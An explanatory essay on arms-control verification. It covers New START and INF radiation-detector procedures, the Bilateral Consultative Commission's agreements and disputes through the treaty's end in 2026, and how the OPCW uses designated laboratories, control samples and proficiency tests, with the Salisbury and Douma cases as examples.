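Hosts have reason to fear that a foreign detector will collect more than it should, while inspectors have reason to fear that the host will tamper with it. Under the INF Treaty's *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, the inspecting side brought three detectors and the host chose one to buy. The host then had 30 days to study it and decide whether to allow that type. Because the host chose the detector, the inspecting side could not set aside an untampered one for examination and keep two it had tampered with for use.

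START I kept the 30-day examination. The host could also partly dismantle each set of equipment without damaging it, and the owners could then retest it. The sets then stayed in the host country in tamper-proof containers. On arrival, an inspection team could spend up to four hours examining the containers and testing the set it had chosen. If someone had tampered with all the containers, the team could use a spare set it had brought, once the host had examined it.

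New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission added to these precautions in two agreements. Agreement 4, of September 2012, let inspectors use special equipment to check the seals on the containers, but only if it was a make that both countries could buy commercially. Agreement 7, of April 2017, let each side put its own seals on the carrying cases. If a seal broke on the way to a site, the leaders of the inspection and escort teams would decide together whether to use the detector, and either side could ask for another check.

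The rules also cover what happens while the parties disagree about equipment. Under the INF memorandum, an item stayed behind if the escort still doubted that it was legitimate, and both team leaders sent their written views to their authorities. New START let the host impound equipment that it thought could serve other purposes, and left the question to the commission or another agreed channel. The inspection could go ahead without the disputed item, which gave the host the advantage until the dispute was resolved.

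A treaty that names a particular model of equipment ties the parties to that model as it ages. Sandia National Laboratories designed the American radiation detectors in the late 1980s for the INF Treaty, and inspectors later used them under START I and New START, whose texts named the makers. In Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*, a manager recalls the team phoning retired suppliers for spare parts. Agreement 7 replaced the makers' names with a general description. Russia examined the new detectors for 30 days before they were approved.

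### What New START kept

New START adopted most of the neutron procedure. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* uses the same formula for the comparison number and the same limits for checking detectors, but applies them to different objects.

| | START I, Agreement 24 | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Cruise missiles declared non-nuclear, and their containers | Objects declared non-nuclear on missile front sections and heavy bombers |
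| Comparison number | Background plus four times its square root | The same, but with a multiplier agreed in the commission if the object stays in place |
| Points measured | Up to four | One |
| Distance for background counts | At least 10 metres | At least 50 metres |
| Counting time | 150 seconds, or 1,000 for one Russian model | 5 to 150 seconds |
| Highest background | 450 counts | 450 counts, unless the parties agree otherwise |
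| Shielding test | Yes, for containers | None |
| Result above the comparison number | Recorded, then further inspection | Recorded |

Some of these differences go back to START I. In September 1995 its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission adopted Agreement 34, *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, which extended the method to objects on missile front sections. The agreement already had the single measuring point and treated the two possible results differently. An object that passes "is, in fact, a non-nuclear object", but inspectors only record a failure, which does not establish that the object is nuclear.

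A failed count therefore did not establish a violation under New START either. The host decided whether to use a detector, but either way had to show "to the satisfaction of the inspectors" that the object was non-nuclear. If the count was too high, the host would have had to persuade them some other way.

The shorter counting times could let a much stronger source pass. A background of 100 counts in 150 seconds is about 3.3 counts in 5 seconds, and four times the square root of 3.3 is about 7.3. Measured as a rate, that margin is more than five times as wide as the margin at 150 seconds. When the inspectors owned the detector, however, they chose the counting time and could insist on the longest.

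### Tolerances for lengths and positions

Most of New START's tolerances were simpler. Inspectors measured each dimension of a missile at least twice and averaged the results, and a measurement within 3 per cent of the declared figure was acceptable. To confirm that they were at the right missile silo, they compared a satellite reading with the declared coordinates. The two matched if they differed by no more than 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, about 370 metres from north to south. A matching reading confirmed the location even if it also matched another silo nearby. The parties evidently accepted that inspectors might occasionally confuse two silos in order to avoid an argument at each one.

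The Bilateral Consultative Commission could add a tolerance when the original text proved too general. In February 2014 it adopted Agreement 5, on the covers that hid the warheads of American Trident II submarine missiles during inspections. The United States had demonstrated the covers at its Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia in 2005, and the question at each later inspection was whether the crew had fitted a cover the same way.

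Agreement 5 reduced that question to a length measurement. After viewing the warheads, the last group of inspectors watched the Americans measure twice from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. The inspectors read both results and averaged them. The average had to be within 3 centimetres of a benchmark, which was 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 for the other. For instance, readings of 25 and 26 centimetres average 25.5 and pass for either type. The inspectors could not tell the types apart from this measurement, but they didn't need to. If the average is outside the range, Agreement 5 specifies only that the inspectors record it.

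### What a measurement rule leaves open

The Swiss field test also showed how a correct calculation can give a wrong verdict. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research organised it in March 2023 to test ways of verifying that a storage site holds no nuclear weapons (Podvig, 2023, *Summary of the Menzingen Verification Experiment*). The inspectors largely followed New START's neutron procedure. An empty container gave 45 counts, above the comparison number of 28, so they reported an anomaly. Lepowsky and colleagues later concluded that neutrons had leaked in from a source in the bunker next door. After the team removed the sources, the inspected bunker gave 1.5 counts.

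The inspectors could not move the containers, so they measured the background radiation outside the bunker. It was almost ten times higher there than inside, and the reading did not include the radiation leaking from the source next door. New START inspectors rarely had this problem because they generally worked outdoors with weapons in known positions. When the same formula was used in a storage bunker, the background reading no longer matched the conditions around the container. Repeating the count with the source still next door would have produced the same false alarm.

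Lepowsky and colleagues point out that a host could hide a radiation source near the detector during the background count, which would raise the comparison number and help a real weapon pass. START I's cap of 450 counts limits the effect, since the comparison number can never exceed 535. A lightly shielded plutonium warhead would probably still fail, but a well-shielded one might pass.

Measuring only neutrons is a more basic limit. Neutron counts can reveal plutonium, but the relevant uranium isotopes emit so few neutrons that a weapon made only with uranium would pass, and would count under New START's wording as "in fact" non-nuclear. Gamma-ray detectors are better at finding uranium, but Agreement 7 required inspectors to take home any detector that could measure anything besides neutrons, probably because gamma rays can reveal details of a warhead's design. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues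 (1990), in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, had already warned that a host could probably evade any method that relies only on the radiation a weapon emits on its own.

The United States and Russia could therefore agree on every neutron count and still disagree about whether neutrons were the right thing to count. No detector could have settled their dispute about the rules for the American submarine tubes, either.

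## How the New START commission negotiated technical differences

When New START's text left a question open, American and Russian officials could take it to the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Article XII created the commission, and Part Six of the protocol set out its powers and procedures. The US government explained both to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The two governments applied these rules from the day they signed the treaty, 8 April 2010, ten months before it took full effect.

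Both sides had identical rights, and each government paid its own costs. The delegations held two regular sessions a year in Geneva and had to hold an additional session whenever either side requested one. Either side could put any question within the commission's powers on the agenda. Between sessions, the two sides communicated through diplomatic channels or the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the offices that exchanged the treaty's official notifications.

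The commission could resolve compliance questions, agree on measures to make the treaty work better, and consider whether the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon. Its most useful power was probably changing the protocol's technical provisions. An amendment to the treaty needed the consent of the US Senate, whereas two commissioners could change a technical provision by signing a document in Geneva. They could not alter substantive rights this way, a limit that the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation presented as protection for the Senate's role. The delegations had to judge whether a change was technical, but each could refuse to sign, so neither was likely to lose a right by accident.

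The commission had no neutral chair with a casting vote. Delegations could rely on their own specialists, but they had no independent expert advisers and no deadline for settling a question. If they could not agree, the question stayed open. A dissatisfied government could keep raising it or complain in public. It could also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

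### What the delegations agreed

The delegations met regularly in the treaty's early years, averaging slightly more than two sessions a year. Defense Daily reported that their thirteenth session since the treaty took effect ran from 29 March to 11 April 2017. The US Department of Defense has published eight numbered agreements from this period, beginning with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012).

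| Agreement | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2012 | How to demonstrate recordings of missile-test data and the machines that play them |
| 2 | February 2012 | Which part of a test flight the recordings must cover |
| 3 | September 2012 | The right to buy the other side's playback machines |
| 4 | September 2012 | Equipment for checking seals on radiation detector containers |
| 5 | February 2014 | Measuring the warhead covers on Trident II missiles |
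| 6 | October 2015 | More time each year to discuss the exchange of missile-test data |
| 7 | April 2017 | A new description of American radiation detectors, and seals for their cases |
| 8 | October 2017 | Dates for two declarations of forces in 2018 |

Half of these agreements concern telemetry, the data that a missile transmits about its performance during a test flight. The treaty provided for the two sides to exchange recordings from an equal number of launches, up to five a year each. Each side needed machines that could play the other's recordings, so Agreement 1 set out how each side would demonstrate its recordings and equipment, and Agreement 3 let each side buy the other's machines. The list of American equipment is detailed enough to include a keyboard, a mouse and two cables.

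Under Agreement 2, the recordings began when the first stage ignited. On a missile with a separate mechanism for releasing its warheads, they ended with the command that detached this mechanism from the final stage. The recordings therefore left out the release of the warheads, probably because neither side wanted to reveal how its missiles did this.

Some agreements added measures to the protocol, and others changed its provisions. Agreement 6 replaced one sentence to give the delegations the first 120 days of each year, instead of the first 65, to discuss telemetry. Agreement 8 moved the end of one reporting period to 5 February 2018, the day the treaty's limits took full effect, so that both governments would declare their forces as of that date.

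Disputes could still arise under the agreements. Under Agreement 1, any question that a demonstration left unresolved went back to the commission. Under Agreement 4, evidence of tampering also went to the commission, unless the two sides agreed on another way to handle it. Settling either matter there would have required the same two delegations to agree again.

Each year the delegations also decided how many launches the telemetry exchange would cover. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* appeared in eight yearly versions from 2012 to 2019. (ICBMs and SLBMs are long-range missiles launched from land and from submarines.) Each version set the number at one launch per side, below the ceiling of five, and each side could choose which of its launches to share. A photograph in *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under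 the New START Treaty* (2013) shows the heads of delegation, John Ordway and Vladimir Leontyev, signing the second version.

All eight decisions met the deadline then in force. The delegations signed the 2015 decision about a year after Russia annexed Crimea, and the 2018 decision two months after Russia's public complaint about the American submarine tubes. Serious disputes inside and outside the treaty evidently did not stop the delegations from doing routine business.

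The commission also settled at least one small rule dispute. Before inspectors counted the warheads on a submarine missile, the host had to copy the missile's identification number "directly on" its launch tube. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013) records a shared understanding that a sign on a stand or cone beside the hatch would satisfy this rule. If the crew put up a temporary shelter over the tube, the number also had to be visible inside it. A cone beside the hatch isn't literally "directly on" the tube, so an inspector looking for a violation could have reported one. After both delegations accepted the looser reading, neither government could plausibly claim a violation.

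### The converted submarine tubes and bombers

The dispute over converted American weapons lasted much longer. The protocol let a government remove a launcher or bomber from the count by making it "incapable of employing" long-range missiles or nuclear weapons, as long as it did so in a way the other side could confirm.

The protocol let a government shorten or narrow a submarine tube until even the government's smallest submarine missile no longer fitted, remove equipment needed for a launch, or develop its own procedure. The United States converted four tubes on each of its 14 submarines that carried Trident II missiles. It reportedly removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the hatches shut. On the B-52H bombers, it appears to have removed equipment that connected a nuclear weapon to the aircraft.

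Russia objected that these changes were reversible. A shipyard could put the gas generator back, unbolt the hatch and load a missile, even if the work was not trivial. On this view, a converted tube resembled an empty launcher, which New START counted towards the limit of 800. Russia's best argument rested on the requirement that the other side be able to confirm the conversion, a right that means little if the converting government alone decides whether the result is good enough.

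The United States replied that the treaty did not require irreversible changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* (2019) reports that Washington insisted it had followed rules Russia had agreed to. The protocol allowed "any" of the listed procedures, so a government that removed equipment did not also have to narrow the tube. Russia could also send inspectors to check that the tubes stayed disabled while the treaty was in force. Russia had reportedly complained about the cost of conversion under START I, which was one reason New START's procedures were simpler.

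The protocol's wording on submarine tubes seems to favour the United States, because it explicitly offered an alternative to making the tubes too small. Russia's concern was still reasonable, since inspections would reassure it only while the treaty lasted and the United States would keep the tubes afterwards. The bomber dispute is harder to judge because almost any change to an aircraft's wiring can be undone. Negotiators had dealt with that partly by requiring nuclear and non-nuclear bombers of the same type to look different to satellites or to inspectors.

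The protocol did not say what should happen if one side remained unconvinced. A government had to exhibit the first converted weapon of each type. After converting a submarine's tubes, it had to make the submarine available for inspection for 30 days. If the other side found a procedure ambiguous, the converting government had to demonstrate it, but the demonstration did not have to convince the other side. A government that developed a new procedure had to discuss it in the commission on request, but according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the government "would not be obligated to delay" using it.

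When American senators approved the treaty in 2010, they foresaw that a demonstration might not be convincing. They required a yearly report on any Russian procedure that remained ambiguous after Russia had demonstrated it in the commission, and on what the US government had done about each case. The senators were worried about Russian conversions, but the same gap in the rules later favoured the United States.

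In the last exchange of data, for 1 September 2022, the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the treaty limit, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023). Counting the 97 disputed tubes and bombers would have raised its total to 897. Russia declared 759.

In 2017 the two governments reportedly considered a joint statement that would have set out their differences without resolving them, but the plan fell through. The statement could have let Russia keep its objection on record without accusing the United States of breaking the treaty.

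The dispute became public in February 2018. Later that year Vladimir Ermakov, the Russian Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, made talks about extending the treaty conditional on full American compliance. Russia also wrote to the US Congress, which was an unusual step. The Federation of American Scientists thought the two sides could and should resolve the matter in the commission, where talks were continuing.

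Inspections continued during these years and totaled 294 by early 2019. President Vladimir Putin eventually dropped his conditions for an extension, and the two countries extended the treaty in 2021 without settling the conversion dispute.

In June 2023 the US government announced that the two sides had worked out additional procedures to address Russia's concern about the submarine tubes. Russia could use them once it resumed full implementation of the treaty, which it never did. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, the B-52H question still needed discussion. The announcement gives only the American view of how close the two sides were, and Russia was still accusing the United States of serious violations that year. But if that account is accurate, the commission had found a practical answer for 56 of the 97 disputed weapons, and politics kept it from being used.

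### Four training silos

In 2018 Russia also complained about four silos at American missile bases. New START counted "silo training launchers", which it defined as full-scale launchers used for training. The United States had reported these four silos as training launchers under START I, but now called them "training silos" and left them out. It argued that they were not full-scale launchers because they were replicas that could not launch a missile.

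The American reading of "full-scale" is plausible, but the change of label after START I gave Russia a fair reason to ask for an explanation. A visit would probably have shown whether the silos could launch anything. Treaty inspections did not cover training launchers, so Russia could have visited only if the United States invited it. Inviting Russia should not have been difficult, since one of the bases had at some point offered the public a tour of its silo.

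### How the commission stopped meeting

The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted inspections before political disputes did. Until 2019 each side regularly used all 18 of its yearly inspections. In 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections but continued to exchange data and notifications. The commission held its last session in October 2021.

In the summer of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States asked to resume inspections. Russia refused, claiming that Western sanctions prevented its inspectors from travelling to the United States. American officials replied that travel was possible. The commission was good at practical questions like whether inspectors could get visas and flights. The delegations planned to discuss the dispute in late November, but Russia postponed the session at the last minute.

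In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was failing to comply with the treaty by refusing inspections and a session of the commission. On 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He objected to American support for Ukraine and wanted future negotiations to include British and French nuclear weapons. The treaty provided for withdrawal but not for suspension. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits but stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February.

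The United States proposed an emergency session in March 2023, and Russia promptly rejected it. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024, held Russia solely responsible for the lack of sessions. The rules required Russia to attend, but no one could force it to, and the commission could not act without both delegations.

The suspension also left the two governments without a forum for settling a new dispute over measurement. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The State Department had high confidence that Russia did not go far over the limit in 2024, but thought it might have done so slightly for part of the year. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would respect the limits, but declined to discuss the American concerns. The State Department accepted that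 inspections and fresh data would not have removed all uncertainty, but they would have given both governments some agreed facts.

The telemetry exchange lapsed too. It required a new decision every year, and without a session there was no decision.

On 22 September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. A US official has since denied that any informal understanding keeps the treaty in effect.

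After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two countries were not holding talks on a replacement, and that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

The tone improved in November. The US ambassador to NATO said a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. At a summit in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026). This has not led to a new commission, and any future one would probably need rules for more than two parties.

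### The Special Verification Commission and the 9M729 missile

New START's negotiators modelled the commission mainly on START I's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, but they also drew on the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission. The Special Verification Commission also had to resolve compliance questions and could act only by agreement. In 1989 it produced the detailed memorandum on how INF inspections would work, including the rules for radiation detectors.

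Its hardest case concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The INF Treaty banned missiles launched from land with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States first publicly accused Russia of testing such a missile, and in 2017 it named the 9M729. Russia admitted the missile existed but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres.

Unlike the dispute over the submarine tubes, this was mainly a reading dispute, because both governments accepted the limit of 500 kilometres but disagreed about how far the missile could fly. American officials said that Russia had flown it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and the Americans suspected that Russia had used this exception, together with the mobile tests, to develop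 a banned missile.

A test flight or a full set of flight data might have settled the question, but the commission could not order either. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The American evidence came from intelligence, which Washington was reluctant to show in full because that could reveal how it had been collected. The commission met in November 2016, for the first time in more than a decade, and again in December 2017, but neither session resolved the dispute.

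In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container and launcher to foreign officers near Moscow. The United States did not attend, arguing that displaying a missile does not show how far it can fly. It left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

Both commissions failed on their most serious cases, although one was about a rule and the other about a fact. A fact is easier to check in principle, but that did not help when neither side had to provide the evidence.

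### Whether such commissions only record deadlock

The New START agreements partly support the view that consultative commissions settle only matters nobody cares about and otherwise record deadlock. None of the agreements required either country to give up a launcher or a warhead. The delegations agreed on cables and road cones, while the question of 97 launchers and bombers remained unresolved for years.

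Small problems can stop inspections. Inspectors who can't agree on a detector's seals or a missile's identification number may have to leave without a result, and each such failure gives one government a reason to suspect the other. By February 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, and the commission dealt with the resulting misunderstandings with little effort. Because it worked in private, a delegation could accept a sign on a cone without anyone at home accusing it of weakness.

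Equal rights helped for a similar reason. Neither side could outvote the other, so both had little to fear from a frank discussion, and every signed agreement had the consent of both governments. If a neutral chair had ruled on the submarine tubes, the losing government might well have ignored the ruling or left the treaty.

The consequences of failing to agree may explain the commission's record better than the importance of each question does. Without a yearly decision on telemetry, neither side received any recordings, so both had a reason to sign. During the dispute over submarine tubes, however, the United States kept leaving the tubes out of its count. It lost nothing by waiting, and Russia could increase the pressure only by threatening other parts of the treaty. If the rules had required disputed launchers to count until both sides were satisfied, the United States would have had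 the stronger reason to settle quickly, and Russia could have held out for better terms.

Because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't check the American statement that the two sides had worked out procedures for the tubes, or learn why the joint statement of 2017 failed. Confidentiality makes concessions easier, but it also lets both governments give their publics incompatible accounts of the same meeting.

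The commission depended above all on Moscow and Washington keeping arms control separate from their other quarrels, which they had largely done since the 1970s, as the Deep Cuts Commission points out. The United States broke with this practice in February 2022, when it suspended its wider talks with Russia on nuclear stability, and Putin went further a year later by linking New START to the war in Ukraine. The commission's rules had not changed, but they were of no use once one government decided not to attend meetings in Geneva.

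## How the OPCW uses independent laboratories to check a result

The OPCW can ask independent laboratories to establish a fact, whereas the New START and INF Treaty commissions could not ask anyone outside the two governments. If OPCW inspectors send a sample away for analysis, at least two laboratories must test it, and the inspected state can keep a portion to test for itself. The laboratories belong to member states, including China, Iran, Russia and the United States, and each has to keep passing the OPCW's tests.

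### From the site to the report

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the rules for samples, including rules for the inspectors and their equipment. A state can reject any inspector by name, but once it receives notice of an inspection, it can't have anyone removed from that team. The OPCW's secretariat keeps and calibrates the equipment. When a team arrives, the state can check each item against its approved description and exclude anything that doesn't match.

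If the inspectors want soil from beside a storage tank, for example, they choose the spot, but staff of the state or the facility normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors take it themselves only if the state or the facility has agreed beforehand. Either way, both sides see where the soil came from.

According to an OPCW leaflet from about 2014, inspectors usually collect 250 grams of soil or 250 millilitres of water, but only 2.5 millilitres of a liquid that may be a chemical weapon. They divide the sample into eight portions. The inspected state gets one, the team uses two on site, and the other five are for laboratories elsewhere. The team seals the containers and keeps a record, called the chain of custody, of everyone who handles them.

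The annex calls for analysis on site where possible, and the state has a right to be present. The team's main instrument is a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates the chemicals in a mixture and records their masses. It can usually detect a chemical at about one part per million. Software then compares the results with an OPCW database of about 5,000 chemicals. A company that wants to protect trade secrets can require a restricted mode that excludes general chemical libraries, so the chemists can say less about what else the sample contains.

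If the team leader thinks outside laboratories should test the sample, the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, chooses them. Governments along the route may not seize or open the containers. Conference slides by Atas show that the samples go first to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands, where staff give them new codes and send them to two designated laboratories. The OPCW does not reveal which laboratories it uses in a case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. That makes it harder for a government to pressure the chemists.

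Each laboratory receives three unmarked containers, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), one of the two American designated laboratories. One container holds the real sample. Another holds a blank, which is similar material without the chemical. The third holds a control, to which the OPCW may have added a chemical of its choice.

If the chemists report a nerve agent in the blank, their equipment is probably contaminated. If they miss the chemical in the control, their failure to find anything in the real sample means little. Their report lists whatever they found in all three containers, and only someone who knows the codes can tell whether a chemical was in the real sample or was added to the control.

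The secretariat compiles the laboratories' results and includes them in the final inspection report, with details of the equipment and methods the laboratories used. The inspectors' report may contain only relevant facts, but inspectors who disagree can attach differing observations, and the state can add written comments. If uncertainties remain, the Director-General has to ask the state for clarification.

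### When two laboratories disagree

The annex has no rule for resolving a disagreement between laboratories. It requires at least two, so the Director-General can send one of the remaining portions to a third. The secretariat can also report that the results differ and let governments weigh them.

The United Nations did the latter in 2013, when OPCW inspectors joined its investigation of the sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus. The UN report printed two laboratories' results side by side, and they differed for some soil and wipe samples from the suburb of Moadamiyah. The investigation came under the UN Secretary-General's own mechanism. UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis* calls for the mechanism's experts to follow a similarly stringent regime.

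Two laboratories can disagree about whether a sample contains a trace of a chemical agent even if neither made a mistake. Contamination in soil is uneven, some instruments are more sensitive than others, and many agents break down before analysis. A well-documented finding from a laboratory whose blank sample showed no contamination is therefore stronger evidence than another laboratory's failure to find the same trace.

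Requiring both laboratories to agree would reduce false accusations but miss more real violations. Suppose each laboratory wrongly reports an absent chemical 1 time in 100 and misses one that is present 1 time in 20. Both would make the same false report only 1 time in 10,000, but at least one would miss a real chemical about 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²). Caution still makes sense, because the OPCW leaflet lists false positives among the biggest challenges in this work, given their political consequences.

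That calculation assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If somebody contaminated the soil before the inspectors divided it, both laboratories would correctly find the same chemical in their samples. Only the chain of custody protects against such contamination.

Russia challenged the samples from the 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun because the OPCW's investigators had never reached the town and had received the samples from other people. But samples that the Syrian government supplied also contained sarin, which made it harder to argue that the government's opponents had tampered with the evidence.

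### How laboratories earn and lose their status

A laboratory in any member state can apply for designation. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists the conditions. The laboratory must be accredited to an international quality standard, have taken part in at least three of the last five OPCW proficiency tests, and have passed its last three with either three As or two As and a B. Once designated, it must normally take a test every calendar year.

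One member state's laboratory prepares the samples for a test, and another's helps evaluate the results. For a recent test with biomedical samples, such as blood, the OPCW (2025) chose Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military medical laboratory to help evaluate the results. Splitting the work between rival governments makes it hard for either to favour its own side.

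In Dstl's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a Dstl scientist says that participants have 15 days after opening the samples to report their results, and that they work weekends and long hours to finish.

The 58th test of environmental samples ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean laboratory helped to prepare the samples, which contained seven chemicals, and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the reports. The OPCW (2026) graded 25 regular participants:

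| Grade | Result in the 58th test | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven chemicals identified, with sufficient data | 12 |
| B | Six of the seven | 8 |
| C | More identified than missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half identified | 2 |

The 25 laboratories earned credit for 147 of 175 possible identifications, or 84 per cent. In 23 of the 28 failures, the laboratory reported the right chemical but did not supply enough data to prove it. Hungary's laboratory reported all seven chemicals and got credit for none. Supporting data matters because a government accused of using chemical weapons will ask its own chemists to examine the evidence, and a correct answer without that data will not convince them.

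Laboratories that already had designated status did much better than average. All eleven that were in good standing and took the test as regular participants got full marks. They included both Chinese and both Russian laboratories, as well as laboratories in Iran, Britain and the United States. If one of these laboratories reports an unwelcome result, the accused government will find it hard to blame incompetence.

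The tests are an imperfect guide to real cases because the chemists know they are being graded. When LLNL wrote up its exercise, participants were also told which container was the blank, as they wouldn't be with real samples.

Participating laboratories can dispute their grades. After the 58th test, they met OPCW staff on 10 February 2026 to discuss the preliminary evaluation, and had two weeks to comment and say whether they accepted it. A laboratory that made a mistake has to explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can take the next test.

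In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 countries. China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States had two each. Fourteen were in Europe, counting Russia's two. None were in Africa, although laboratories in Nigeria and South Africa got Bs in the latest test. The OPCW keeps a separate list for biomedical samples, which require more sensitive methods.

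Four of the 29 laboratories were under temporary suspension. Judging by the OPCW's table of grades, these were probably the Japanese, Polish and Romanian laboratories and one of the Indian ones, since only they lacked the necessary record. A suspended laboratory can't receive real samples until it regains good standing, and the OPCW can also withdraw its status altogether.

Many designated laboratories belong to defence ministries, so they aren't independent of their own governments. To prevent any single government from controlling the result, the OPCW uses at least two laboratories, hides the identity of the samples and tests every laboratory's work.

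### The control sample in the Salisbury case

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. Dstl scientists at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and asked the OPCW to check the identification.

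An OPCW team took blood and environmental samples in Britain. It also collected portions of samples that British investigators had taken earlier, so the laboratories could check Porton Down's result on the same material. In its summary report of 12 April, the OPCW said the laboratories had confirmed the British identification and that the chemical was highly pure. It named the chemical only in the full report for member states.

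Two days later Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, read out what he said were the confidential findings of the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's designated laboratory. According to Lavrov, Spiez had found BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people by causing confusion and hallucinations, and a substance used to make it. He said that NATO countries had possessed BZ, and asked why the OPCW had not mentioned it. He acknowledged that Spiez had also found A-234, a Novichok agent, but called its high concentration suspicious.

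In an update published on 18 April, the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, explained that the OPCW's own laboratory had put 3Q, a precursor of BZ, into the control sample. Both designated laboratories had correctly found it there, and it had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. He added that the laboratories had identified no other chemical besides the nerve agent.

This explanation is convincing because anyone who read a laboratory's raw report without the codes would see the planted chemical and the nerve agent together. But it doesn't resolve the contradiction between Lavrov, who said that Spiez had found BZ itself, and Üzümcü, who said that only the precursor was present. The Spiez report remains confidential. Spiez left the OPCW to respond but said it had no doubt that Porton Down had identified a Novichok.

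Even if Lavrov's account of the document was complete, it did not help Russia much, since by that account an outside laboratory had found the same nerve agent as the British. But the public had to trust the secretariat about what was in the control. The secretariat could have strengthened its answer by leaving a sealed list of the control chemicals with someone independent before it sent out the samples.

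Espionage also threatened the confidentiality of the laboratories' work. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that in April it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had tried to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked near its headquarters. It said they had planned to travel on to the laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland.

The retest identified the poison convincingly enough that the OPCW's members, including Russia, agreed in 2019 to add Novichok agents to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. It could not show who had made the poison or brought it to Salisbury, though the poison's purity suggested a skilled producer.

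A second poisoning showed the limits of the chemical evidence. In June 2018 two people in nearby Amesbury fell ill after handling a small bottle of the poison, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. The OPCW confirmed that it was the same chemical but could not say whether it came from the same batch, because the Salisbury samples had been exposed to weather and nobody knew how the bottle had been stored. British prosecutors relied instead on evidence such as camera footage and travel records to charge Russian suspects, whom Russia has not handed over.

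### The dissent over Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a besieged town near Damascus, and rescuers blamed poison gas. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which investigated reports of chemical attacks in Syria, first reached the site two weeks later. By then the Syrian government and Russian forces controlled the town, and the inspectors never examined the bodies.

The laboratories found no trace of a nerve agent. American officials had suspected sarin as well as chlorine, so this result contradicted the suspicions of a government that strongly supported the investigation. The laboratories did find various organic compounds containing chlorine. In its final report of March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. Two yellow industrial gas cylinders lay in the buildings, one on a roof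 terrace above rooms where many people had died and the other on a bed.

Two OPCW inspectors disputed how the mission had interpreted this evidence, and their objections became public through leaked documents in 2019. One, a chemist who had helped draft the mission's first report, complained in June 2018 that his managers' edited version overstated the evidence. He wrote that some of the chlorinated compounds were present at only one or two parts per billion, and that they could have come from ordinary sources such as household bleach. According to leaked minutes, toxicologists consulted that month did not think the victims' rapid collapse and heavy foaming at the mouth fitted chlorine exposure.

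The other was Ian Henderson, an engineer, who examined the cylinders and the holes in the concrete. In an internal assessment, he concluded that both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. If he was right, the scene was staged, as Syria and Russia maintained. Henderson repeated his case to members of the UN Security Council in January 2020.

The OPCW hired outside investigators to find out how the documents had leaked. Their report, released in February 2020, found that both men had breached confidentiality. Director-General Fernando Arias said the men were not whistleblowers and had refused to accept that the evidence did not support their views. According to the OPCW, Henderson had not been a member of the mission and lacked access to much of its material, while the chemist had left in August 2018, before the mission did most of its work. Three outside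 experts had analysed the damage for the mission's final report and found it consistent with falling cylinders.

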